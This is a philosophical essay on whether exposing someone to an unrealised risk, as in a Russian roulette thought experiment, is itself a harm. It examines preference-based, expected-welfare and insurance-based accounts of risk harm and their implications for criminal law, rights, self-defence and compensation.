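# Whether Imposing a Risk Is Itself a Harm

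## What a pure risk is and why it matters whether it harms

People constantly put one another at risk, on the roads and at work, and usually no injury results. The ethics of risk, a part of moral philosophy that overlaps with the theory of private law, studies these cases, among others. Some philosophers hold that being at risk is itself a harm, separate from the injury that might have followed. Others hold that a risk that leads to no injury harms nobody, although creating it can still be wrong. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou describes the denial that risk harms as the dominant view and argues against it.

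Much of the debate uses examples of Russian roulette, and Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives a simple version called Roulette. Shooter goes into the room where her housemate, Target, is asleep, points a gun at her and pulls the trigger. By luck, no bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. Suppose also that Target sleeps through it and never finds out, so that she wakes up in the same health and with the same plans as the night before. Bowen assumes everyone will agree that what Shooter did matters morally, but it is hard to explain why.

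He asks separately whether a risk of harm is itself harmful and whether imposing it matters because it is harmful. The answers can differ. Someone might think that risks harm the few people who mind being in danger for its own sake, but deny that this explains what is wrong with Roulette, since Roulette looks just as wrong when Target is not one of those people. The questions are easy to confuse because answering yes to both gives a simple explanation: Shooter wronged Target by harming her, and harmed her by putting her at risk.

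Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, uses "the Harm View" for the claim that imposing a pure risk is pro tanto wrong when and because the risk is harmful. A pro tanto wrong is wrong in one respect, though other reasons may outweigh it. Maheshwari treats harm as sufficient for this kind of wrong, so the Harm View is compatible with some risks being wrong for other reasons. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, reverses the explanation for deliberate attacks, holding that such attacks can harm people because they wrong them.

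### Pure risk, risk harm and outcome harm

The word "risk" has several technical meanings. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists among them an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value (roughly, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). Lung cancer is a risk in the first sense and smoking is a risk in the second. Writers on risk and harm usually mean the probability. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, defines a risk of harm as a positive probability of a harmful event, and adds that the size of the risk depends on both how bad the event would be and how likely it is.

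Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, sets two further conditions for a pure risk. The risk does not lead to the harm it threatens, and the potential victim has no awareness of it or beliefs about it. In his example, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe counts a risk as impure if the harm happens or if the person at risk learns of it and becomes frightened, so Roulette would stop being a pure case if Target woke at the click of the hammer.

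A pure risk can arise without anyone creating it. Stefánsson imagines a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. If being at risk is bad for Target in Roulette simply because of the danger she was in, it ought to be bad for this woman too. That doesn't follow if it is bad for Target only because of how another person treated her.

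Outcome harm is the harm that someone suffers when the risked event happens; in Roulette it would have been Target's death. Risk harm is the harm, if there is one, of being exposed to the risk, whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who believes in risk harm thinks that Target suffered it even though the gun did not fire. On this view, she would also have suffered it if the gun had fired, which raises the awkward question of how to add it to the harm of her death.

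### Causing a harm and being one

Suppose Shooter confesses over breakfast. Target might be terrified. Bowen imagines her buying a lock for her door, spending nights at friends' houses, or even moving out. Everyone in the debate can accept that all of this is bad for her, but it comes from her finding out, and she might never have found out.

Maheshwari distinguishes two claims people can make when they call a risk harmful. The contingent claim is that a risk is harmful because of what it leads to, such as fear or costly precautions. The constitutive claim is that being at risk is itself a way of being worse off in some respect, even without further effects. This is an old distinction in the theory of harm. *What it means for an event to harm* borrows an illustration from the philosopher Ben Bradley: smoking is harmful because of what it causes, such as lung cancer, while pain is harmful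 in itself to the person who feels it. The dispute over pure risk is about whether being at risk is also harmful in itself.

The contingent claim is much easier to accept, but it covers fewer cases than one might expect. Maheshwari imagines Bill driving recklessly towards a pedestrian who sees him, panics and jumps clear. The panic is a harm. If the pedestrian is blindfolded, Bill's driving is just as dangerous and seems no less wrong, but it causes no panic.

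She also doubts that the risk always causes the fear. Suppose the real chance of a crash was one in a thousand, but the pedestrian took it to be one in two. The pedestrian's terror may then come from her exaggerated belief about the danger, or from her anticipation of a crash, and it becomes unclear whether the one-in-a-thousand risk was even a necessary part of the cause. This complication does not arise in Roulette, where Target has no beliefs about the risk. Pure risks are used as test cases because they remove the contingent harms of fear and precaution, so anyone who still says that Shooter harmed Target has to defend the constitutive claim.

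### Two accounts of harm

Whether Target lost anything depends partly on what harm is. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls the counterfactual account the dominant theory. On this account, an event harms you if you are worse off than you would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says more formally that an event is overall harmful for a subject if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. The "closest possible world" is the way things would have gone if the event had not happened and as little else as possible had been different.

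The account is morally neutral. A falling tree can harm you as much as a person can, a dog can suffer harm, and someone who injures an attacker in justified self-defence still harms him. Applying the account to Roulette means comparing the morning Target actually had with the morning she would have had if Shooter had stayed in bed. On the face of it, the two mornings are the same.

The set-back account comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. It holds that you are harmed when a legitimate interest of yours is set back, and that your interests are the things in which you have a stake. Feinberg divided them into ulterior interests, which are personal goals such as a career or political power, and welfare interests, which are things almost anyone needs to pursue any goals, such as health and freedom from coercion. Merely wanting something, however badly, does not give you an interest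 in it. As Rowe notes, people who think that risks harm have welfare interests in mind. They must name a welfare interest that Shooter set back without affecting Target's body or mind.

Feinberg is associated with both the interest-based and the counterfactual accounts of harm. The two overlap because a theory of harm has to explain both what kind of good a person loses and what to compare her condition with. Feinberg took the good to be her interests and used a counterfactual test for the comparison. Other philosophers apply the counterfactual comparison to a person's overall well-being instead, and Bowen uses a version of this approach.

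The choice of comparison can change whether someone counts as harmed. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a taxi driver whose negligence breaks a passenger's leg on the way to the airport. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. Overall, he is far better off than he would otherwise have been, so it looks as if the driver did not harm him. Feinberg admitted that this clashes with common sense. Perry instead compares the passenger with how he was before the accident, and does not let gains to some of his interests offset losses to others. On this view the driver harmed him, because his leg was sound and is now broken.

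Perry's comparison does not obviously show that Target was harmed, though, since she is also much as she was the night before. The answer in Roulette depends on whether safety itself counts among the goods being compared. If it does, she was worse off by either standard while the gun was pointing at her. Those who count safety disagree about which good it belongs to; the candidates include satisfied preferences, safe options and dignity.

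### Three kinds of probability

If a risk is a probability, the kind of probability also matters. A subjective probability is how strongly a person believes that something will happen. In Rowe's example, Jane believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow. Someone with different evidence may reach a different figure, and neither figure is the true one.

An evidence-relative probability is how strongly the available evidence supports the claim that something will happen. With one round in a six-chambered revolver and a freshly spun cylinder, the evidence supports a one-in-six chance that Shooter kills Target. The probability is the same even if Shooter feels sure, on a hunch, that the gun won't go off.

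An objective probability depends on facts outside anyone's mind. Writers on risk often interpret it as a frequency. On this reading, the probability that a fair coin lands tails is 0.5 because the share of tails approaches one half as the number of tosses grows. Stefánsson explains that, read the same way, a 0.1 risk that Beth will have a heart attack means that 10 per cent of the people relevantly similar to her have one. That group is her reference class, and choosing it is difficult because Beth belongs to many groups at once. Stefánsson prefers to understand objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts.

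The three can differ in a single case. By the time Shooter pulls the trigger, the cylinder has stopped with an empty chamber in line. Someone with an X-ray image of the gun would have put the risk at zero, but given Shooter's evidence it was one in six, so it is unclear whether Target was at risk. Rowe uses such difficulties to argue that neither subjective nor objective risk can harm anyone, and Stefánsson's ideal reasoner is part of a reply to him.

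### What hangs on the answer

Many moral and legal principles already rely on the concept of harm, and many of them would be easier to extend to Roulette if Shooter had harmed Target.

Whether a pure risk harms matters for criminal law. John Stuart Mill's harm principle permits restricting a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and Feinberg held that preventing such harm always counts in favour of a criminal statute. If putting Target at risk harmed her, the principle clearly lets the state stop Shooter. If it did not, a follower of Mill has to find the harm somewhere else. That isn't difficult for a general ban on Russian roulette, because with one round in six chambers about one trigger pull in six fires a shot, and the principle ordinarily covers expected outcome harm as well as actual outcome harm. It is harder when a court punishes this particular Shooter after a game in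 which no shot was fired. Maheshwari mentions dangerous driving and the careless handling of firearms, often classed as "victimless crimes", as offences that could have victims if risk itself is a harm.

Pure risks also raise a problem about rights. Many theorists hold that a right's stringency, meaning how much it takes to override it, depends on how much its holder would be harmed if someone failed to respect it. Your right not to be tortured is far more stringent than your right not to be slapped, because torture would be far worse for you. Target's right that Shooter not play roulette with her seems very stringent. But if Target suffered no harm when Shooter failed to respect that right, this view gives no basis for its stringency. Counting the risk itself as a harm solves the problem only if that harm is large, since a slight harm would make her right only about as stringent as the right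 not to be slapped. Whether people have rights against risk at all, and what other than harm might ground them, is a separate dispute.

Self-defence raises another problem for the view that pure risks are harmless. Most theorists hold that you may injure an attacker only in proportion to the harm you avert. Suppose a third housemate sees Shooter raise the gun and can stop her only by breaking her arm, but the chamber is empty. If the risk harmed nobody, the rescuer averted no harm, so breaking Shooter's arm was disproportionate. Also, if Shooter has not made herself liable to injury, she keeps her right against it, and since people may usually defend their rights, it seems she may fight the rescuer off. One possible reply is to judge proportionality by what the rescuer had reason to expect when she acted. Bowen grants that all three problems have plenty of possible replies, and claims only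 that theorists would have an easier time if risk were harmful.

Rowe adds a problem for person-affecting views, which hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If Target lost nothing, someone who holds such a view cannot appeal to harm to explain what was bad about Shooter's act.

In practice, the question matters most for compensation. In tort law, the part of private law under which people sue for injuries, claimants normally need to show a foreseeable loss or harm. Rowe points out that if pure risks are harms, many more acts would call for compensation, and Adam would have a complaint against the drunk driver who missed him. But Adam might have a claim even if pure risks are not harms. Perry argues that compensation generally makes up for a setback to an interest, and that some setbacks to interests are not harms. David McCarthy has argued that people can owe compensation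 for imposing a risk even when doing so harms nobody.

The compensation at stake could still be very large. Climate change exposes many people, living and future, to the risk of losses that a much smaller number will suffer. If the exposure is itself a harm, then, as Maheshwari notes, compensation should not be limited to those who lose their homes or crops. The majority who escape these losses would also have a claim, and governments and insurers would have to count the harm of exposure on top of the losses they already expect.

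## Risk as a frustrated preference

If people who come through a danger unhurt can claim compensation for harm, they must have lost something. In a 2003 article, *Is Risk a Harm?*, the legal theorist Claire Finkelstein proposed that they lost something they wanted, which was not to be in danger. On her view, Target could complain that she would rather not have had a gun pointed at her, and that Shooter acted against that preference while she slept. Some writers speak of desires instead of preferences, but the difference doesn't matter here.

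### Finkelstein's argument

Finkelstein's example is an aircraft. Bill neglects to repair its engine and flies it anyway, with passengers on board. Suppose that they know nothing about the defect and that the aircraft lands on time. Her argument that Bill has harmed them goes like this:

1. During the flight the passengers belong to the group of people flying in defective aircraft, who die more often than people flying in sound ones.
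2. The passengers would prefer to belong to the safer group.
3. A person's well-being at a given time depends on how far the world at that time is the way she actually prefers it to be.
4. So the passengers' well-being during the flight is lower than it would have been if Bill had repaired the engine.
5. Lowering someone's well-being in this way harms her, so Bill has harmed the passengers, even though they landed safely.

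The third step is the controversial one, because it assumes that well-being depends on more than feelings. Suppose you want a friend to keep a secret, and she tells it at a party. Nobody who hears it treats you differently, and you never find out. On this theory your life has still gone slightly worse, because the world is not as you wanted it to be. In the same way, a risk could harm passengers who spend the flight asleep or reading. Bowen notes that the argument only needs frustrated desires to be one bad thing among others. But someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter will reject the third step.

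The passengers may not be thinking about engines, and Target, who is asleep, is not thinking about guns. Bowen uses "actual desires" to mean roughly the desires a person would report if asked, so a sleeping person can have them.

Finkelstein also holds that the harm "does not evaporate" once it is clear that nobody will be hurt. A headache that clears up before landing was still bad for the passenger who had it, and she thinks of the hours in danger in the same way. (If the aircraft does crash, she thinks that the outcome harm absorbs the risk harm, which raises problems of its own.)

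### Actual and informed preferences

People's actual preferences can be strange or mistaken. Perry and the legal philosopher John Oberdiek have both used this against Finkelstein, and together their objections form a dilemma about which preferences should count.

Suppose first that people's actual preferences count. Perry points out that people can prefer almost anything, so someone might prefer a risky situation to a safe one, in which case the risk would not harm him. Oberdiek thinks the theory of well-being fails even before anyone applies it to risk, because people often prefer things that are bad for them out of ignorance. Bowen gives the example of a person who wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If satisfying actual preferences is all that makes a life go well, eating the pie seems to be good for him.

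The natural repair is to count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts. If he knew about the allergy, he would probably stop wanting the pie. But Oberdiek argues that on this version "risk just disappears". A fully informed passenger knows whether the aircraft will crash. If it will, she wants to avoid the crash itself, which is an ordinary outcome harm. If it won't, she has no reason to want a different aircraft.

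Bowen rejects Finkelstein's conclusion but thinks she can answer both objections. He replies to Perry that a risk does not harm someone who doesn't mind it, and that a desire theorist should be happy to accept this. Many people hold desire theory because it lets a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her.

Bowen answers the pie case by distinguishing what is good in one respect from what is good overall. The pie is good for the man in one respect, because he wanted it, and bad overall, because the allergic reaction frustrates many of his other desires. Bowen compares two people who eat the pie and fall ill, only one of whom wanted it. The one who didn't want it seems to have done worse, so the satisfied desire must have been worth something. He admits that this may not work for every mistake. If you choose one treatment over another only because you wrongly think that the other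 would hurt and this one won't, it is hard to see how getting the painful treatment you chose was good for you in any respect.

Bowen replies to the second objection by distinguishing knowledge of a risk from knowledge of its outcome. Suppose the allergy causes a reaction only half the time. Someone could know that he has the allergy and how often it causes a reaction without knowing whether it will do so today. He would be informed about his choice ex ante, and he might well decline the pie because of the risk. Likewise, if the passengers knew about the engine and how often such engines fail, but not how this flight would end, they would prefer another aircraft. Oberdiek himself allowed that someone might work out a notion of "sufficiently informed" preferences that leaves some room for risk.

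It is difficult to say which facts we should imagine Target knowing. In Roulette, the empty chamber is already in line when Shooter pulls the trigger, which is a fact about the circumstances, not the outcome. If we imagine Target knowing this, the risk disappears, as Oberdiek said. If we imagine her knowing only that one chamber in six holds a round, the risk remains, but we need a reason for leaving out the other fact. Bowen mentions a general version of this problem. If the world is deterministic, someone who knew everything about the present could work out the future. He suggests asking instead what a reasonably informed person would prefer. That probably saves the argument, but whether Shooter harmed Target would then depend on how much a reasonably informed person would know about the revolver.

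Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, rejects Finkelstein's view on both readings. He finds it implausible that someone who knew whether she would go on enjoying a good would also want it to be secure, which is close to Oberdiek's point. If the view is about actual desires, he finds it difficult to see how satisfying a desire for security benefits a person who never learns that she was secure. Finkelstein's defenders can reply with cases like the secret told at the party. If the gossip was bad for you even though you never heard about it, then a frustrated preference for security can be bad for Target even if she never learns of the risk. Readers who think the gossip did you no harm have reason to side with Herington.

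### Wanting safety for its own sake

Bowen's own objection is compatible with the claim that frustrated desires can be bad for people who never learn of the frustration. It concerns why people want to be safe.

Bowen starts from the case of Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he doesn't go. His desire for snow was satisfied, yet the snow doesn't seem to have done him any good, a verdict Bowen takes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Bowen calls a desire non-derivative if a person wants something for its own sake, and derivative if she wants it only for the sake of something else. Dan's desire for snow was derivative, and Bowen concludes that only non-derivative desires affect how well a person's life goes.

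His second case, inspired by Derek Parfit, supports the same conclusion. A person wants to eat the last apple on a tree. In one version she can reach it, and in the other she needs a ladder, which luckily is nearby. In the second version she satisfies a desire for the ladder as well as one for the apple. If derivative desires counted, she would be better off for having needed the ladder, which is hard to believe.

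Target's desire not to be at risk looks derivative, like Dan's desire for snow. She wants Shooter to put the gun down because she doesn't want to be shot. Her non-derivative desire is to stay alive and unhurt, and she wakes up alive and unhurt. If Bowen is right, Shooter frustrated only a desire that doesn't affect Target's well-being, and so did not harm her. The same is true of the passengers once they have landed.

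*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on whether derivative desires ever count towards well-being. Derivative desires are hard to tell apart from non-derivative ones, there may be no purely instrumental desires, and some intuitions suggest that instrumental desires do affect well-being in their own right. The paper takes those intuitions from a later work by Heathwood, whose judgement about Dan is the one Bowen relies on.

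A defender of Finkelstein could therefore deny Bowen's premise, but she would then have to explain the apple case. She might say that satisfying a derivative desire does you no good, while frustrating one does you harm. This would give the right answer about the ladder and still count Target as worse off, but it gives the wrong answer in a small variation on Dan's case. Suppose no snow falls, but the resort has made its own and Dan skis happily all weekend. His desire for snowfall went unsatisfied, yet he doesn't seem to have lost anything. Target is in much the same position, since she didn't get the safety she wanted but did get what she wanted it for.

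The other way to resist Bowen is to say that people want safety for its own sake. He finds this hard to believe, and gives the example of Bloggs. She does not mind whether she suffers a certain harm, because she would be fully compensated for it, yet she wants not to be at risk of it. Her reason can't be anxiety or a general dislike of gambling, because the compensation already takes these into account. Without those reasons, her desire looks very odd. Our ordinary desires to be safe don't look odd, and Bowen explains this by saying that we have them only because we want to avoid harm.

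Bloggs is indifferent only because of the compensation. She presumably still dislikes the harm itself, just as someone who takes a well-paid but unpleasant job would rather have the money without the work. So she still has the desire that Bowen's case needs her to lack, but the payment outweighs it. Bowen could fix this by imagining someone who would not mind the harm even without compensation. That person's wish to avoid the risk of it would look at least as odd as Bloggs's, so the flaw does little damage to his argument.

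One of Herington's cases gives better evidence for a non-derivative desire. Ava, Bao and Carol live similar lives until they are thirty, when they all have their hearts tested. Ava learns that she has a congenital defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect but is told she is healthy because of a laboratory mix-up. Carol really is healthy. The chance of surviving ten years with the defect is less than 3 per cent, but Ava and Bao both survive. All three die in a car accident on their fortieth birthdays, having made the same choices and had the same successes.

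Herington says that many of us would prefer Carol's life to Bao's, even knowing that the two lives would feel exactly the same. If so, these people can't be preferring a calmer or longer life, and they seem to want safety for its own sake. Because nobody put Bao at risk, disapproval of a wrongdoer can't influence the answer.

But Herington notes that we have a strong reason, ex ante, to choose Carol's life, since Bao's expected well-being is so much lower. That reason is to avoid an early death, and someone imagining the choice may find it hard to set aside, even after hearing that Bao's heart will hold out until she is forty. The preference for Carol's life may come from the non-derivative desire that Finkelstein needs, or only from a habit of avoiding danger that we formed for other reasons.

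If some people want safety for its own sake, then Shooter would harm such a housemate, but not one who wants safety only to stay alive. Bowen finds this difference odd, and it is one of his reasons for denying that harm explains what is wrong with Roulette.

One might say instead that everyone would want safety for its own sake under ideal conditions, but Bowen thinks this assumes what it is supposed to prove. The claim is also circular if people would want safety because imposing risks is morally significant, since their desire was meant to explain that significance.

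### How much harm a frustrated preference does

Since the trouble comes from the preference for safety, Maheshwari considers whether Finkelstein could use the preference not to be injured instead. While Bill's aircraft is in the air, it is not yet settled whether it will crash, so perhaps the passengers' preference not to be injured goes unsatisfied until they land.

She tests the idea with a common way of measuring the harm of a frustrated preference, which is to multiply the preference's intensity by the length of time for which it is frustrated. Suppose your preference not to be injured has an intensity of 10. In one case Bill exposes you to a 50 per cent risk of injury for an hour, and in another to a 1 per cent risk for an hour. The harm is the same in both cases:

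10 (intensity) × 1 (hour) = 10

The calculation doesn't include the size of the risk, so it implies that Bill would harm you just as much by imposing a one-in-a-hundred chance of injury as an even chance. If imposing the risk is wrong because of the harm, it also implies that he would wrong you just as much, which can't be right.

She then changes the duration. If you face a 50 per cent risk for an hour and nothing happens, the harm is again 10. If you face the same risk and the injury comes after one minute, the risk harm is only 10 × 1/60, or about 0.17. So the risk harms you less when it leads to an injury, although Bill's act seems worse then. This second result is less of a problem than the first, because someone who believes in risk harm can add the harm of the injury to the 0.17 and get a much larger total.

 

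The formula also gives a strange result for Roulette, because the danger lasts only a few seconds. Suppose that Target's preference to stay alive has an intensity of 1,000 and that Shooter points the gun at her for five seconds. The harm is 1,000 × 5/3,600 hours, or about 1.4. If a neighbour's music frustrates a preference of hers with an intensity of 1 for two hours, the harm is 2, so the music is worse for her than the Russian roulette.

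One way to account for the size of the risk is to multiply by its probability as well. That gives 5 for the 50 per cent risk and 0.1 for the 1 per cent risk, which ranks them correctly. But an even chance of injury doesn't half-frustrate your preference not to be injured. Either you are injured or you aren't, and the 5 is the amount of frustration you should expect. Someone who adopts this formula is therefore claiming that the risk lowers expected welfare, not that it frustrates a preference.

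The alternative is to return to preferences about risk itself. Most people mind a 50 per cent risk much more than a 1 per cent risk, so the preference can be stronger when the risk is larger. This also puts risks in the right order, but it relies on the desire that Bowen considers derivative. Finkelstein's defenders therefore face a choice between a preference that plainly matters to well-being but is insensitive to the size of the risk, and one that is sensitive to it but may not matter to well-being.

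Maheshwari has other objections to using preferences about risk. If people prefer to be free of all risk, then almost everything anyone does harms somebody, because even a drive to the shops puts others at some risk. She grants that there may be a slight reason against such acts, but objects to calling them harms, because most people think we have strong reasons not to harm others, and those reasons would become trivial. Finkelstein could limit the preference to serious risks that people haven't agreed to. But she would then need people to have quite specific preferences, and a baby on board has none. The size of each passenger's risk also depends on the choice of reference class.

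People's preferences also differ. Maheshwari imagines a passenger who loves flying in defective aircraft because the danger gives her an adrenaline rush, and another who wrongly believes that a high chance of death will bring her good fortune. Bill doesn't frustrate either preference, so on Finkelstein's view he harms neither passenger. Yet he still seems to act wrongly by flying them.

Finkelstein's defenders could accept that Bill doesn't harm the two risk-lovers and say that his act is wrong for another reason, such as that he had no idea what they wanted. But that reason would apply equally to the ordinary passenger in the next seat, so it is unclear what her frustrated preference adds. Both risk-lovers also want the danger for the sake of something else, a thrill in one case and good luck in the other. If derivative desires don't count, their liking for danger matters no more to their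 well-being than the ordinary passenger's dislike of it matters to hers.

### Zhou's defence

Zhou defends a desire-based account of risk harm, which he acknowledges is widely unpopular. He claims that people exposed to unwanted risks of harm can suffer harm. He reaches the same conclusion in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), from four claims: people suffer harm if and only if they are worse off than they were before; being worse off is a matter of well-being; a risk is simply the probability that something will happen; and well-being depends on the satisfaction of desires.

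Limiting the account to unwanted risks answers Perry's objection, because the account no longer implies that danger harms people who like it. Comparing a person's risk with her earlier risk, as Perry also does, is a larger change. This makes no difference in Roulette, but it matters for Bao, who has had her heart defect since birth. There was no earlier time when she was safer, so on this comparison the defect can't have harmed her, however much she would have wanted to be without it.

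The change also affects ordinary flights. A passenger in a sound aircraft is at slightly more risk than she was in the departure lounge, and she would rather not be. If that is enough to make the risk unwanted, every flight harms its passengers a little, and Maheshwari's objection about trivial harms applies again. On the more plausible reading, a risk is unwanted only when a person would not accept it for the sake of the journey, so safe flights cause no harm but Bill's flight still does.

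Zhou thinks the most formidable objection to his account is that there is no such thing as risk harm. To answer it, he needs only some cases in which a risk harms someone. Bowen argues that risk is not harmful, but he allows for such cases in his fallback position, on which risk harms only people who want safety for its own sake. If Zhou's claim is that unwanted risks *can* be harmful, it is compatible with this fallback.

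The claim that unwanted risks are generally harmful is harder to defend against Bowen. A risk is unwanted if a person has a desire against it, whatever her reason. Target certainly doesn't want to be at risk, but for Bowen it matters whether she would still want to avoid the risk if she had no desire to avoid being shot. An account of harm from unwanted risks has to show either that she would or that derivative desires count after all. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on whether derivative desires count, which shows that Bowen's premise is open to dispute, but the example of Dan and the artificial snow suggests that he is right about cases like Target's. The preference for Carol's life over Bao's is more promising for Zhou because it seems to be common, but it would need to persist among people who had fully taken in that Bao's heart would not fail.

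Even then, Zhou would have answered only one of Bowen's two questions. He would have shown that risks often harm people, but not that the harm is what makes Shooter's act wrong.

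## Risk as a present cost: expected welfare, insurance and willingness to pay

Someone who thinks that Shooter harmed Target doesn't have to rely on what Target wanted, because danger may make people worse off whether they mind it or not. Danger lowers a person's expected welfare, which is the average of her possible levels of well-being, each weighted by its probability. Insurers charge for protection against danger. People also give up money to live with less of it, and governments use those payments to decide how much to spend on safety. These facts may seem to show that anyone in danger is already worse off, since she has worse prospects and would pay to improve them.

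Nobody disputes these facts. The difficulty is in getting from prospects and prices to a claim about how well somebody's life is going.

### The fall in expected welfare

Suppose that the rest of Target's life is worth 100 to her if Shooter leaves her alone and 0 if Shooter kills her tonight. With one round in six chambers, her expected welfare as Shooter pulls the trigger is:

5/6 × 100 + 1/6 × 0 ≈ 83

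Shooter has lowered the victim's expected welfare by about 17. To show that this is a harm, we need the further premise that how well off a person is at a given time depends partly on her prospects at that time. The premise has some appeal, since we congratulate people on a job offer before they start the job, and we pity someone with a bad diagnosis while she still feels fine.

Measuring the loss in expected welfare avoids much of the trouble with preferences about risk. A larger risk lowers expected welfare by more, and a defective aircraft worsens a baby's prospects even though the baby has no preferences about engines. The measure also gives sensible results for beneficial risks. Suppose an unconscious patient has a 50 per cent chance of dying without an operation, and the operation kills 2 per cent of patients and cures the rest. A surgeon who operates exposes her to a risk of death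 but raises her expected welfare, so he doesn't harm her.

The harm in Roulette is also large, as it must be to explain why Target's right against Shooter is so stringent, but it is too large. Suppose that Target will live another sixty years if nobody shoots her, and that each year is worth the same to her. Shooter has lowered her expected welfare by a sixth, or the equivalent of ten years of life. If that loss is itself the harm, Shooter has harmed Target as badly as someone who took ten good years from her, even though she will live all sixty.

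One could multiply the fall by how long it lasts, as Maheshwari does with frustrated preferences, but a loss lasting five seconds would then be close to zero. To get a figure in between, we would have to count only a fraction of the fall, and the calculation doesn't provide a way to choose that fraction.

It is also unclear whose probabilities to use. On Shooter's evidence, Target's expected welfare falls to 83, but on the evidence of someone with an X-ray image of the gun, it stays at 100. On Target's own subjective probabilities, it never fell, because she was asleep and believed nothing about the gun. So the loss of 17 seems to depend on what Shooter knew, and it is hard to see how that could make Target worse off. An objective probability would avoid this problem, but in Roulette the position of the cylinder has already settled whether the gun will fire.

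Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on policies that reduce fatal risks, separates the question of which policy to choose from the question of whether someone's life has gone worse because she was once at risk. If two policies differ only in that one gives somebody a higher risk of dying early, Adler thinks the other will normally be the better choice, because it gives that person better prospects. Expected welfare is a very good guide to choice, and it gives Shooter an overwhelming reason to leave the gun alone, but it doesn't follow that Target has lost anything by breakfast.

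### Is a chance of benefit a benefit?

If lowering someone's expected welfare harms her, then raising it should benefit her, so a chance of benefit would itself be a benefit. Suppose a colleague enters your name in a free prize draw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of $50,000. You don't win, and she never mentions it. Your expected winnings were $50, so on this view she did you about as much good as if she had put $50 in your wallet. That is hard to believe, since you could have spent the $50.

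Medical examples are more persuasive. A doctor gives an unconscious, dying patient a drug that saves one patient in three. It has no side effects, but it doesn't work, and she dies exactly when she would have died without it. Her family may well be grateful that he gave her a chance. But their gratitude makes sense even if she gained nothing, because he did the best he could for her with what he knew. People who draw lots for a single donated organ, including those who lose, also seem to care that everyone had a chance. The fairness of the draw explains this at least as well as a small benefit to each loser would.

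Expected welfare alone can't support the claim that Shooter harmed Target but the colleague did you no good, because the colleague raised your expected welfare just as Shooter lowered Target's. Anyone who makes that claim would have to point to some other difference, such as how Shooter treated Target.

### What an insurance premium measures

Insurance might seem to be better evidence of a present cost, because people spend money on it. Take someone who has $10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $9,900 of it this year. Her expected loss is $99. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. A simple way to build this in is to set her utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, equal to the square root of her wealth:

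- Utility if she loses nothing: √10,000 = 100
- Utility if she loses $9,900: √100 = 10
- Expected utility: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 99.1

Having $9,820.81 for certain would give her the same utility, since 99.1² = 9,820.81, so she would pay at most about $179 for full cover. That is about $80 more than her expected loss, a difference economists call the risk premium. An insurer with thousands of such customers pays out an average of about $99 for each, so any price between $99 and $179 would improve both sides' prospects.

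The risk premium seems to support the view that imposing a risk is itself a harm. The $99 accounts for a loss that may come later, so the other $80 seems to be the price of the uncertainty itself.

But the calculation includes no term for the badness of being at risk. The loss would lower her utility by 90 units, so a 1 per cent chance of it lowers her expected utility by 0.9. Paying $179 also lowers her utility by 0.9, which is why it is the most she would pay. This premium exceeds the expected loss only because some of the dollars she would lose in a disaster matter much more to her than the dollars she would spend on cover. If the year passes without a loss, her utility is 100, the same as if she had never been at risk. So the insurance argument is the expected-welfare argument with the fall in expected welfare converted into dollars.

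Suppose two neighbours, Rosa and Iris, each face this risk because the same careless electrician wired their houses. Rosa finds out and pays $179 for full cover, Iris never finds out, and neither house catches fire. The electrician has cost Rosa $179, and she would be right to complain even though her house is still standing. Iris still has her $10,000. If the risk had cost her as much as she would have paid to remove it, she would have ended the year no better off than Rosa, but she is $179 better off.

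A defender of risk harm could reply that Rosa, unlike Iris, had cover during the year, and that the two were equally well off until Rosa's policy expired unused. This is right about their prospects, since Rosa had a certain $9,820.81 and Iris had a gamble that was worth the same to her. But then Iris must have recovered her whole loss when the year ended without a fire. A loss measured by an insurance premium therefore disappears once the danger has passed, contrary to Finkelstein's view that risk harm remains.

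People sometimes pay to take on risk, as lottery players do when they pay more for a ticket than its expected winnings. A Gresham College lecture groups insurance with lotteries because both spread the risk of rare events across a large population. If paying to remove a risk showed that the risk was harming the buyer, paying to take one on ought to show that it was benefiting her. What people pay seems to reflect how much the possible outcomes matter to them and how much they like gambling.

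Target would have had even less use for insurance than Iris, because an insurer can replace money but cannot give a dead person anything. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* similarly leaves life insurance out of its analysis, because how much people buy depends on what they want to leave to others, not on how much they value their own safety.

### Risks to things that people can sell

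A risk sometimes causes a present loss even though the harm it threatens never happens. Suppose you own a bond that trades at $100. The company that issued it makes a reckless investment, a rating agency downgrades the bond, and the price falls to $80. A year later the investment pays off and the company repays you in full. If you sold in the meantime, you lost $20. Even if you didn't, you were poorer for a year, because you could have sold the bond for only $80 and a bank would have lent you less against it.

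Lottery tickets work the same way. A ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $50,000 might sell for about $50. A thief who takes it before the draw has taken something worth about $50, even if the ticket later loses, because the owner could have sold it.

These losses depend on the owner being able to sell. Target could not have sold her chance of waking up, either before Shooter came in or at a discount afterwards. The chance was valuable to her only because she might wake up, and she did. Some prices do depend on a person's chances of survival, and an insurer who knew about Shooter would probably charge Target more for life insurance. That would be a real cost to her. But no insurer knows about him, and the higher premium would be a contingent harm, like the price of a new lock.

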